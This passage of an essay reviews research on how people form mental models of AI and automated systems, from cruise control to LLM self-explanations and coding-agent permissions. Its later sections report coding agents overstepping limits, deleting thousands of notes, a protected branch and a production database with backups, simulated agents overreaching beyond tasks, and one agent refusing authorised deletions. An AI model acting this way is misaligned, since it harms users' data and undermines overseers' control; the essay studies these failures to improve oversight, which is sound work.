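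Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the second attempt failed. They judge whether a pattern is worth teaching by two numbers:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all the model's errors

error ratio = errors that fit the pattern ÷ correct answers that fit the pattern

A pattern with low coverage leaves most errors unexplained, and one with a low error ratio makes people reject too many correct answers. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, which means the model is wrong at least once in every three cases. The alarm network can illustrate how the choice of pattern matters:

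| Pattern to teach | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The network is silent | 100% | 0.25 |
| x is below 0.5 | 100% | 0.33 |
| x is below 0.5 and y is above 0.5 | 100% | 1 |
| y is above 0.5 but below 1 − x | 100% | No correct answers fit |

The third pattern is inexact but needs no subtraction, and it passes the test easily. An overseer who used it to decide when to check would check twice as often as necessary but miss no errors. So an approximate description of a system's errors can be more useful to her than an exact description of its outputs.

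Real models fail in less regular ways. Stringham and colleagues examined how older language models did on 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each one required. For GPT-3.5, five skills passed the test and covered 37.6 percent of its errors. Only one skill passed for the more capable GPT-4o, and it covered 11.2 percent, so someone who learned that pattern perfectly would still have no warning of almost nine in ten of its errors.

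Teachable patterns existed, but the automated methods differed in how well they found them. Simply giving a language model the wrong answers and asking what they had in common came close to recovering the known patterns in some cases, but the method Mozannar and colleagues had used did not.

Stringham and colleagues also changed their measure, asking people to anticipate whether the model would succeed on a question. Teaching the patterns helped people do this, although it had not improved the team's accuracy in the earlier work. The two results are compatible because a person may correctly decide not to use the model but be unable to answer the question herself. Parakh, Bowers and Feigh make the same point in *Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust*, where they plan an experiment with a naval strategy game. A player can rightly reject a bad recommendation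 and still lose because her own decision is bad.

Knowledge of the task may therefore matter at least as much as knowledge of the system. Walsh and Feigh (2023), in *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams*, varied both in a map-based decision task. People with incomplete information about the task scored about 13 percent lower than people with complete information about the task and their AI teammate. People who lacked information about both scored about 22 percent lower. The difference of roughly 9 points estimates the value of knowing about the AI, but it is a rough estimate because each figure has a standard error of about 5 points.

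### Whether drivers act on what they know

People in the laboratory tasks could stop and think about each decision, but drivers have to remember what they know about a system, recognize a situation where that knowledge applies, and act before the car gets there.

Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, studied how the first description drivers receive affects what they later believe. The doctoral thesis *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* gives the results. Fifty-one people drove the same 56 kilometers of simulated highway three times over six weeks, with identical adaptive cruise control. Beforehand, one group read a correct description that included the system's limits, another read an idealized description that omitted them, and a third read a description that included problems that never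 occurred.

| Description | Trust over the three drives | Attention to likely problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Drivers prepared for them from the start |
| Idealized | Fell steadily and did not recover | Drivers prepared only after meeting them |
| With problems that never occurred | Started lower, then rose steadily | Caution about the false problems had faded by the second drive |

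The experimenters measured attention by giving drivers a visual side task. Correctly informed drivers did less of it when they approached a situation the system might not handle. They did so before anything had gone wrong, which is good evidence that correct information can change what people do.

The trust ratings are harder to interpret. All three groups used the same system, so its reliability can't explain why trust rose in two groups and fell in the third. The drivers seem to have judged the system by whether it did what they expected. People who know about a failure beforehand can therefore experience it without losing trust, which is useful if they also know how to respond. But rising trust doesn't show that people are relying on the system in the right situations.

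Accurate knowledge also faded in a second study in the thesis, in which 15 people read the owner's manual and then drove a real car with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. Their trust and learning leveled off after about three and a half hours of driving. They tended to forget limits they never encountered, much as pilots forget conditions that almost never matter. The thesis recommends reminding drivers of these limits periodically.

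In *Should I take over?* (Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, 2019), 28 people sat in a simulator and watched videos of a partly automated car driving through a city. They pressed a button whenever they thought the car could no longer handle the situation. One group had read about the car's functions and limits, while a comparison group had received no information. The readers did not appear to make better decisions than the comparison group.

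This result is a particular problem for the argument for exact maps. The experimenters had used the written descriptions to decide which videos required the driver to take over, so the readers had the information they needed to answer correctly. According to Boelhouwer and colleagues, the readers' mental models did not seem to have changed enough. A driver may remember that the car has trouble with certain situations and still not recognize one when it appears. With so few participants, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

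The different settings may also explain why the correct description helped in one experiment and not in the other. The highway drivers covered the same route three times and felt the system working, while the city participants watched varied scenes in a car they were not controlling. Boelhouwer and colleagues later proposed an in-car digital tutor that could teach drivers about the car's functions as they used them.

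Knowledge may also affect what drivers do without changing how much they say they trust a system. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, studied how 26 drivers responded when the system failed. The drivers' mental models of the system influenced their reactions, but their trust in it did not. Similarly, the notes about woodpeckers improved people's decisions, but Cabrera and colleagues found no significant change in how much people said they trusted the AI. If better-placed trust means better-placed reliance, researchers have to measure it by what people do.

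The term "mental model" also needs a clear definition. The nurse's mental model, m(x), predicted the alarm's output. In Bansal and colleagues' work, a mental model predicts whether the output is correct. A driver could be perfect at one kind of prediction and bad at the other, and a questionnaire about a car's limits may partly measure both.

*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 88 studies, found that the concept of a mental model remains fragmented. Some studies evaluate people's understanding of one particular system, while others look for their general theories about a kind of system. The review concludes that researchers choose their methods more by the type of system and the habits of their field than by a theory of what a mental model is, especially in work on predictive and explainable AI and on automated driving, the two fields compared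 here. The methods include interviews, drawings, card sorting and prediction tests, and the review warns that their results are difficult to compare. The disagreement between the two driving experiments may therefore be partly due to differences in measurement.

### Could a complete map make people overconfident?

An overseer can mistake a map with no gaps for proof that someone has checked the system thoroughly. The map might make her more certain without making her any better at spotting mistakes, in which case she would have been safer with an obviously incomplete account.

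Some of the evidence fits this worry. People who saw a model's formula for apartment prices corrected the model's worst mistake less than people who didn't, and readers of exact specifications were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Cabrera and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was correct. But these results don't isolate the effect of completeness. The apartment experiments compared a formula with no formula, and the later ones suggested that people corrected the mistake less because of distraction more than misplaced confidence.

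Other evidence suggests the opposite. In the highway experiment, drivers trusted the system too much at first only when the description left out its limits. Walsh and Feigh found that people with complete task information thought they had performed better than people with incomplete information, and they had.

Unlike these complete accounts, an exact map covers every output without marking the wrong ones. Drivers who read the correct description of adaptive cruise control learned where it would have problems. An overseer who mistakes an exact map for a full account of the system is in much the same position as the drivers who read the idealized description. Those drivers soon met the problems and lost trust, but an overseer whose system seldom fails could go on trusting it for years.

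Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, propose a model of reliance that shows how overconfidence could arise even in a careful reader. They assume that people follow their own judgment when they feel sure. When they feel unsure, they follow the AI with probability

r = 1 − (share of confident cases in which the AI disagrees with them)

Suppose the overseer of the alarm network is sure of the right action when x is above 0.5 but doesn't know it when x is below 0.5. She studies the right half of the map and finds that the network always does what she would do. Disagreement is zero, so r is 1, and she always follows the network on the left. But the triangle is on the left, where the network is wrong on a quarter of the inputs, and her check of the right half has led her to accept all of those mistakes.

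This follows from the model's assumptions, which Amin and colleagues base on earlier experiments about trust and test mainly in simulations. A real overseer might remember that she had checked only one half. A complete map could make that harder to remember, because it lets her compare far more cases with her own judgment than she would meet in ordinary work, and every agreement adds to her trust.

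No study appears to have tested whether completeness itself causes overconfidence. An experimenter could give two groups the same map of the alarm network, telling one that it is exact and complete and the other that it is a summary. Both groups would then decide when to override the network and rate how sure they were. If the first group was more confident and accepted more of the mistakes in the triangle, the label would be harmful. A third group could receive the map with a note that it shows what the network does, not whether the network is right, to test whether this simple warning is enough.

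## Language models and agents, which have no exact map

Engineers have fully mapped only systems that take a few inputs. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A short paragraph is about 100 tokens long, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible texts of that length.

That number alone doesn't rule out an exact map. The ACAS Xu network also has far too many inputs to list, and Sotoudeh and Thakur mapped slices of it by describing whole sets of inputs at once. But their method needs piecewise linear units. Nearly all language models use a step called attention, which multiplies quantities that each depend on the input and then applies an exponential function. The result is curved, so an exact map could describe only a version of the model altered to be piecewise linear, as with the upright-pendulum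 controller.

Text is also hard to group into sets. Two inequalities define the range of saturations between 88 and 93, but no simple condition on tokens identifies every message in which a patient describes chest pain.

A language model's outputs are also hard to map. Many products pick each output token at random, with probabilities that the model computes, so one prompt can lead to different answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain a short script in which one function returned whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses to the same prompt, Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses. An engineer could map the probability of the mistake instead of a single output, but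 would first have to choose which mistake.

Choosing is difficult because people don't agree on what counts as "the same behavior" in free text. The ward alarm either sounds or stays silent, so anyone can tell whether two of its outputs match. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out unstable cases, such as a story whose main character changed from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a trivial edit to the prompt. Most overseers would say the two stories show the same behavior, but someone studying which names a model favors would not.

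For a narrow enough use, something close to an exact map is still possible. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether patients had heart disease, using a fixed template that described features such as age group and type of chest pain. If each of the nine features in the template's example had three possible values, there would be 3^9 = 19,683 descriptions. An engineer could run the model on all of them and record its most likely answer to each. The table would be exact for that template and model version, but it wouldn't cover the same facts typed in a different order.

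### What sampling can and cannot replace

Without a map, engineers try a model on many inputs and count what happens. Suppose a hospital tests an assistant on 10,000 randomly chosen messages from patients and never sees it recommend a dangerous dose. If the true rate of dangerous recommendations is p, the chance of 10,000 clean trials is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0003

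At 95 percent confidence, the hospital can rule out only rates of dangerous recommendations above about 3 in 10,000, so a million uses could still include about 300. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take about three million trials with no dangerous recommendations.

The calculation also assumes that future messages resemble the ones in the test. They might not if the hospital opens a children's ward, or if someone finds a way to phrase a request that gets the assistant to give a dose it shouldn't. An exact map doesn't need this assumption inside its domain, because it covers rare and hostile inputs as well as common ones.

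Sampling has some advantages over a map of decision regions. It shows how often each behavior occurs in practice, and if a doctor marks each sampled answer right or wrong, it also gives direct evidence about the error boundary.

It can also reveal behaviors nobody thought to look for. Karvonen and colleagues ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and collected 30 responses to each. A second model flagged unexpected behavior, and an AI agent then ran 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause, editing the prompt each time and measuring how often the behavior still appeared. A complete investigation cost about one or two dollars. In one case, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

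An overseer who had to query a map would probably never have asked about the word "hooked". But a search like this can miss rare behavior even on the prompts it covers. If none of 30 responses to a prompt shows a behavior, the behavior could still occur in nearly 10 percent of responses to that prompt.

### Explanations in place of a map

Overseers of language models usually get an explanation in words, often from the model itself. Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations help predict what it will do. They collected answers and explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A panel of five language models then predicted, with and without the explanation, how each model would answer a slightly different case, such as a patient who differed in one or two features.

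The explanations raised the panel's accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. To compare models that were easy and hard to predict, Mayne and colleagues divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

(score with explanation − score without) ÷ (100% − score without)

A rise from 70 to 80 percent, for instance, removes a third of the errors. The actual explanations removed between 11 and 37 percent.

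Mayne and colleagues also calculated how well a predictor could do if it always knew the model's most likely answer, which is the knowledge an exact map of those answers would provide. For Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, this knowledge would remove 78 percent of the errors, compared with 36 percent for the self-explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91 and 35 percent. Self-explanations therefore gave less than half the benefit of such a map, which nobody can compute for language models in general. Even the map would leave some errors, because the models sometimes gave less likely answers.

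A model's account of itself may not contain much inside information either. Mayne and colleagues replaced the self-explanations with ones that models from other families had written for the same answers, and about nine-tenths of the benefit remained. The share of errors removed fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 models and from 30.2 to 28.0 percent for the Claude 4.5 models. The researchers take the drop as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

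Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 percent of explanations led every member of the panel to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, although its explanation implied that it would let the car continue straight again.

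All of these predictors were AI systems, but Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people. The participants saw how GPT-4, a model from 2023, had answered a yes-or-no question, then predicted its answer to a changed version. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?" Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant read that mail carriers had less dangerous jobs than some other workers, concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

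That resembles the overconfidence that critics of exact maps worry about, although these explanations were neither exact nor complete. The study is small, and some of the changed questions were easy enough that people needed no help. Still, a two-point gain is evidence against the idea that a readable explanation gives people a good grasp of a model.

### Which kinds of explanation help

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth compared self-explanations with verbalized feature attributions. A feature attribution estimates which parts of the input most influenced the output. Verbalizing it puts that estimate into a sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentence". Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted their answers to another question about the same passage, for 1,204 pairs of questions. The table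 shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| What the predictor saw | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| The most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| That sentence with its most influential word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| The model's short justification, written after its answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
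| The influential evidence, rewritten fluently by another model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| The most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

The step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of its information was about the passage rather than the particular model. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama and an average of 18.2 when it predicted the other two models. Fluency mattered little, since the rewritten evidence read more smoothly than the plain template but helped far less.

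In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) argues that highlights, written justifications and step-by-step reasoning give complementary views of a model, and that no single form is enough for every task. For example, when a model checks a claim against evidence, highlighting "Rodney" in the claim and "Rodney" in the evidence as a linked pair shows that the model matched the two names, which highlighting the name alone doesn't show.

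That is a good reason to offer different explanations for different purposes, but not to give one overseer several at once. In Hong and Roth's comparison, adding the most influential word to the most influential sentence lowered the gain for all three models, and nearly halved it for Llama. Hase and Bansal's combination of four methods also did little to help their students.

Explanations can also come from tools that read the numbers inside a model as it runs. Karvonen and colleagues tested three such tools. One answers questions about the numbers, another describes them in words, and the third breaks them into labeled features. An AI predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior. None of the tools made it more accurate than reading the conversation alone. The result was the same with two other predictors, and when another model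 spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

The tools usually picked up both the concept that the edit changed and the behavior in question, but they hardly ever linked the two. The tool that writes descriptions produced an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered. Similar tools had helped in earlier tests where researchers trained a hidden quirk into a model. Success on planted behavior therefore seems a poor guide to how much a tool will help with behavior that arises on its own.

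Karvonen and colleagues note that anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt and see what happens. This is the closest equivalent to looking up an input on a map. Running the prompt works well for a chatbot, but if the system is about to delete a folder, running it may cause the deletion that the overseer wanted to predict.

### Guessing from a few answers

Most users see no explanation and form their expectations of a model from the answers they happen to get. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of how people who see a model get one question right or wrong judge its chances on another. People generalized in consistent ways, but the models' successes and failures did not match their expectations. When mistakes were serious, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than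 weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted them on questions they got wrong.

Those models are several generations old, but the reason for the mismatch remains. People assume that a system that handles one case will also handle cases that seem similar to them. That assumption works for the ward alarm, where a patient at 86 is much like a patient at 87, but it fails for Gemma and the script, where a programmer would regard renaming "max" to "a" as no change.

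People also bring expectations from other products. Hoefer watched 18 people use a calendar that turned spoken accounts of their day into entries. The calendar generally handled long, rambling accounts well. But some participants gave it short, stiff commands because they had learned to talk that way to Siri, and one felt the need to "speak like a computer" after using Zoom's transcription. The computer science students were the most cautious. Some participants relaxed as they saw what the calendar could do, though most never tested its limits.

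One remedy is to teach people where a model fails, but Stringham and colleagues found that the errors of better models fit fewer teachable patterns.

### Misjudging what an agent may do

An agent is a language model that can act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending email. Its settings determine what it may do without asking, so its users can experience something like mode confusion.

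Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 episodes from public problem reports about Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI. In each episode, the coding agent or its controls did something the user had not expected.

| What went wrong | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The control existed, but the user couldn't see what it covered | 17 | Safety rules loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool, so its other edits bypassed them |
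| The user treated a written instruction as an enforced rule | 5 | A user asked to see a list before the agent deleted old notes, and it deleted thousands of current ones |
| The user didn't know that the software could do something | 5 | The user's sign-in email address ended up in saved versions of the code |
| An enforced control failed | 3 | The agent deleted a branch of the code although a rule against this was listed as active |

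Two of the episodes closely resemble the confusion between the A320's two descent modes. In both, what the agent could do depended on a state that the user could not see. A "demo mode" for sharing the screen switched off one user's project permissions for three days, while the tool's diagnostic reported no problem. In another product, users chose full access and told the agent never to ask for approval, yet it refused to delete files they had told it to delete, because a hidden setting for each task overrode the one on the screen.

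In 16 of the 30 episodes, the user noticed the problem only after damage had occurred. No report describes anyone noticing beforehand, but this means little because Yan included only episodes with real consequences, and problems caught in advance rarely have them. One person also classified all the episodes and chose well-documented cases, so the counts don't show how common each kind of failure is.

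The episodes do suggest a use for exact maps, even though the language model itself has none. The part of an agent that enforces permissions is ordinary software, which engineers can map. Such a map could show which actions each rule blocks in each mode, including the hidden ones. Engineers would have to build it from the enforcement code rather than the list of settings, because the rule against deleting branches was on the list but did nothing. Overseers could use the map to see what the agent is able to do, but they couldn't predict from it what the model will try.

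Knowing the rules is also not enough if people then approve the wrong actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, a second had a model review them, and a third wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

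People in the third group had the simplest possible account of the controls, because they had written it. Yet their setup blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than a setup in which people approved every action (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 32). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went through, about 60 percent of the possible number, and people had personally approved 133 of them. The three setups differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which feature caused the difference. But the 133 approvals were failures to judge whether an action belonged to the task rather than failures to predict the agent, since the screen described each action before the person agreed to it.

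Professionals also have an incomplete picture of their agents. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners often understood an agent through what they could watch or review, such as its changes and logs, and were much less sure what it did out of view or with their data. Salerno and colleagues warn that a user who keeps clicking "approve" may be tired, so software shouldn't treat the clicks as a lasting preference.

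A correct action can also be an unwelcome surprise. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. The students trusted it least (3.1 out of 5) when it drafted and sent an email to a professor, and they wanted it to ask first on that task (4.65 out of 5). They objected when it acted without showing them a preview, even if they rated the result a success. Pochampally and colleagues compare this to pilots' surprise when automation does something correct but unexpected. Seeing the agent's next step would have been enough for the students, without a map of everything it might do.

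Even that look takes time and attention. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a common failure in which users can't tell what an agent is doing, has done or plans to do. One of its examples is a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and the backups in about nine seconds, compared with the roughly 47 seconds the Strasbourg crew had. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched an agent use websites with deceptive designs. Watching helped avoid more of the deceptions overall, but participants tended to focus narrowly on the agent's actions, missed some of the tricks on the page, and failed to step in at the right moments.

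### Letting an AI system read the map

If people are too slow or too distracted to use an exact account, an AI system might use it for them. The most direct evidence comes from Imandra, the company that sells the region decomposition tool. *Imandra CodeLogician* (Lin, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model translates a program into a formal language, the company's tool lists the program's regions and checks its properties, and the language model turns the results into an answer.

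Their benchmark has 50 programs, including a warehouse controller and a reactor safety system, with three questions about each. Five language models read the code without the tool and scored between 0.53 and 0.60 out of 1. Lin and colleagues report that the tool closes a gap of 41 to 47 percentage points.

That figure doesn't measure how well a language model reads an exact map. Lin and colleagues used their own system's answers as the correct ones, so the system scores 1.0 by construction. If a model had misread a list of regions, the benchmark would have counted the misreading as correct. Other language models did the grading.

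One of the seven measures is especially harsh. It asks how many distinct behaviors a program has and compares the answer with the tool's count of regions:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + log₂(difference + 1))

A model that answers 99 when the tool counts 100 regions gets only half marks. Models averaged 0.19 on this measure, compared with 0.75 for following the order in which a program makes its decisions. An overseer seldom needs the exact number of regions, which can change when someone merges those that lead to the same action.

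The individual cases are more persuasive. One program, based on the London Stock Exchange's rules, was supposed to keep certain orders active until an auction had finished, so it moved their expiry to one clock tick after the auction's scheduled end. Another feature could delay the end of the auction by one tick. The tool found that an order could then expire at the moment the auction ended, which the rules were meant to prevent. Each feature worked on its own, so a programmer who tested them separately would have missed the problem.

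This benefit is real for programs, but no comparable tool can list the decision regions of the language model that reads the result. That model also translates the code, and if it makes a mistake, the map will exactly describe the mistranslated program instead of the original.

Researchers also use AI readers as cheap substitutes for people when testing explanations. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that such readers can score well without using the explanation. The team asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's occupation from a short biography. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier got wrong, so a reader that always gave the correct label would score 0.5.

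On several datasets, readers scored above 0.7 with only a description of the task and the names of the categories. The classifier was wrong on half of the cases, so a reader who agreed with it on all the others would still have to match 40 percent of its errors to reach 0.7. The readers apparently made many of the same mistakes as the classifier because they found the same cases confusing. Adding explanations raised scores only slightly for three of the four readers.

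The content of an explanation sometimes made no visible difference. For a classifier that separated dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the label. The average score was 0.712 with both methods.

Hiding the category names created a different shortcut. When the experimenters replaced "surgeon" with a label such as "Class_0", the best-scoring explanation only revealed which occupation each label stood for and contained nothing about how the classifier made its decisions. Poché and colleagues caution that these results do not prove that the readers ignored the explanations, and the gains were larger on a dataset where the categories were hard to tell apart.

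An AI reader's success with an exact map would therefore need a further check, such as giving it a map with deliberate errors to see whether its answers change to match. If they do, the result is good evidence about AI overseers but much weaker evidence about people. In Hong and Roth's study of yes-or-no questions, explanations raised AI readers' accuracy by an average of 15 to 30 points, depending on the reader, while people gained two. On the questions that people also answered, the AI reader's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guesses. People and AI readers also have different limits, since the eight-term formula that left people worse at predicting apartment prices would not hinder a language model with a calculator.
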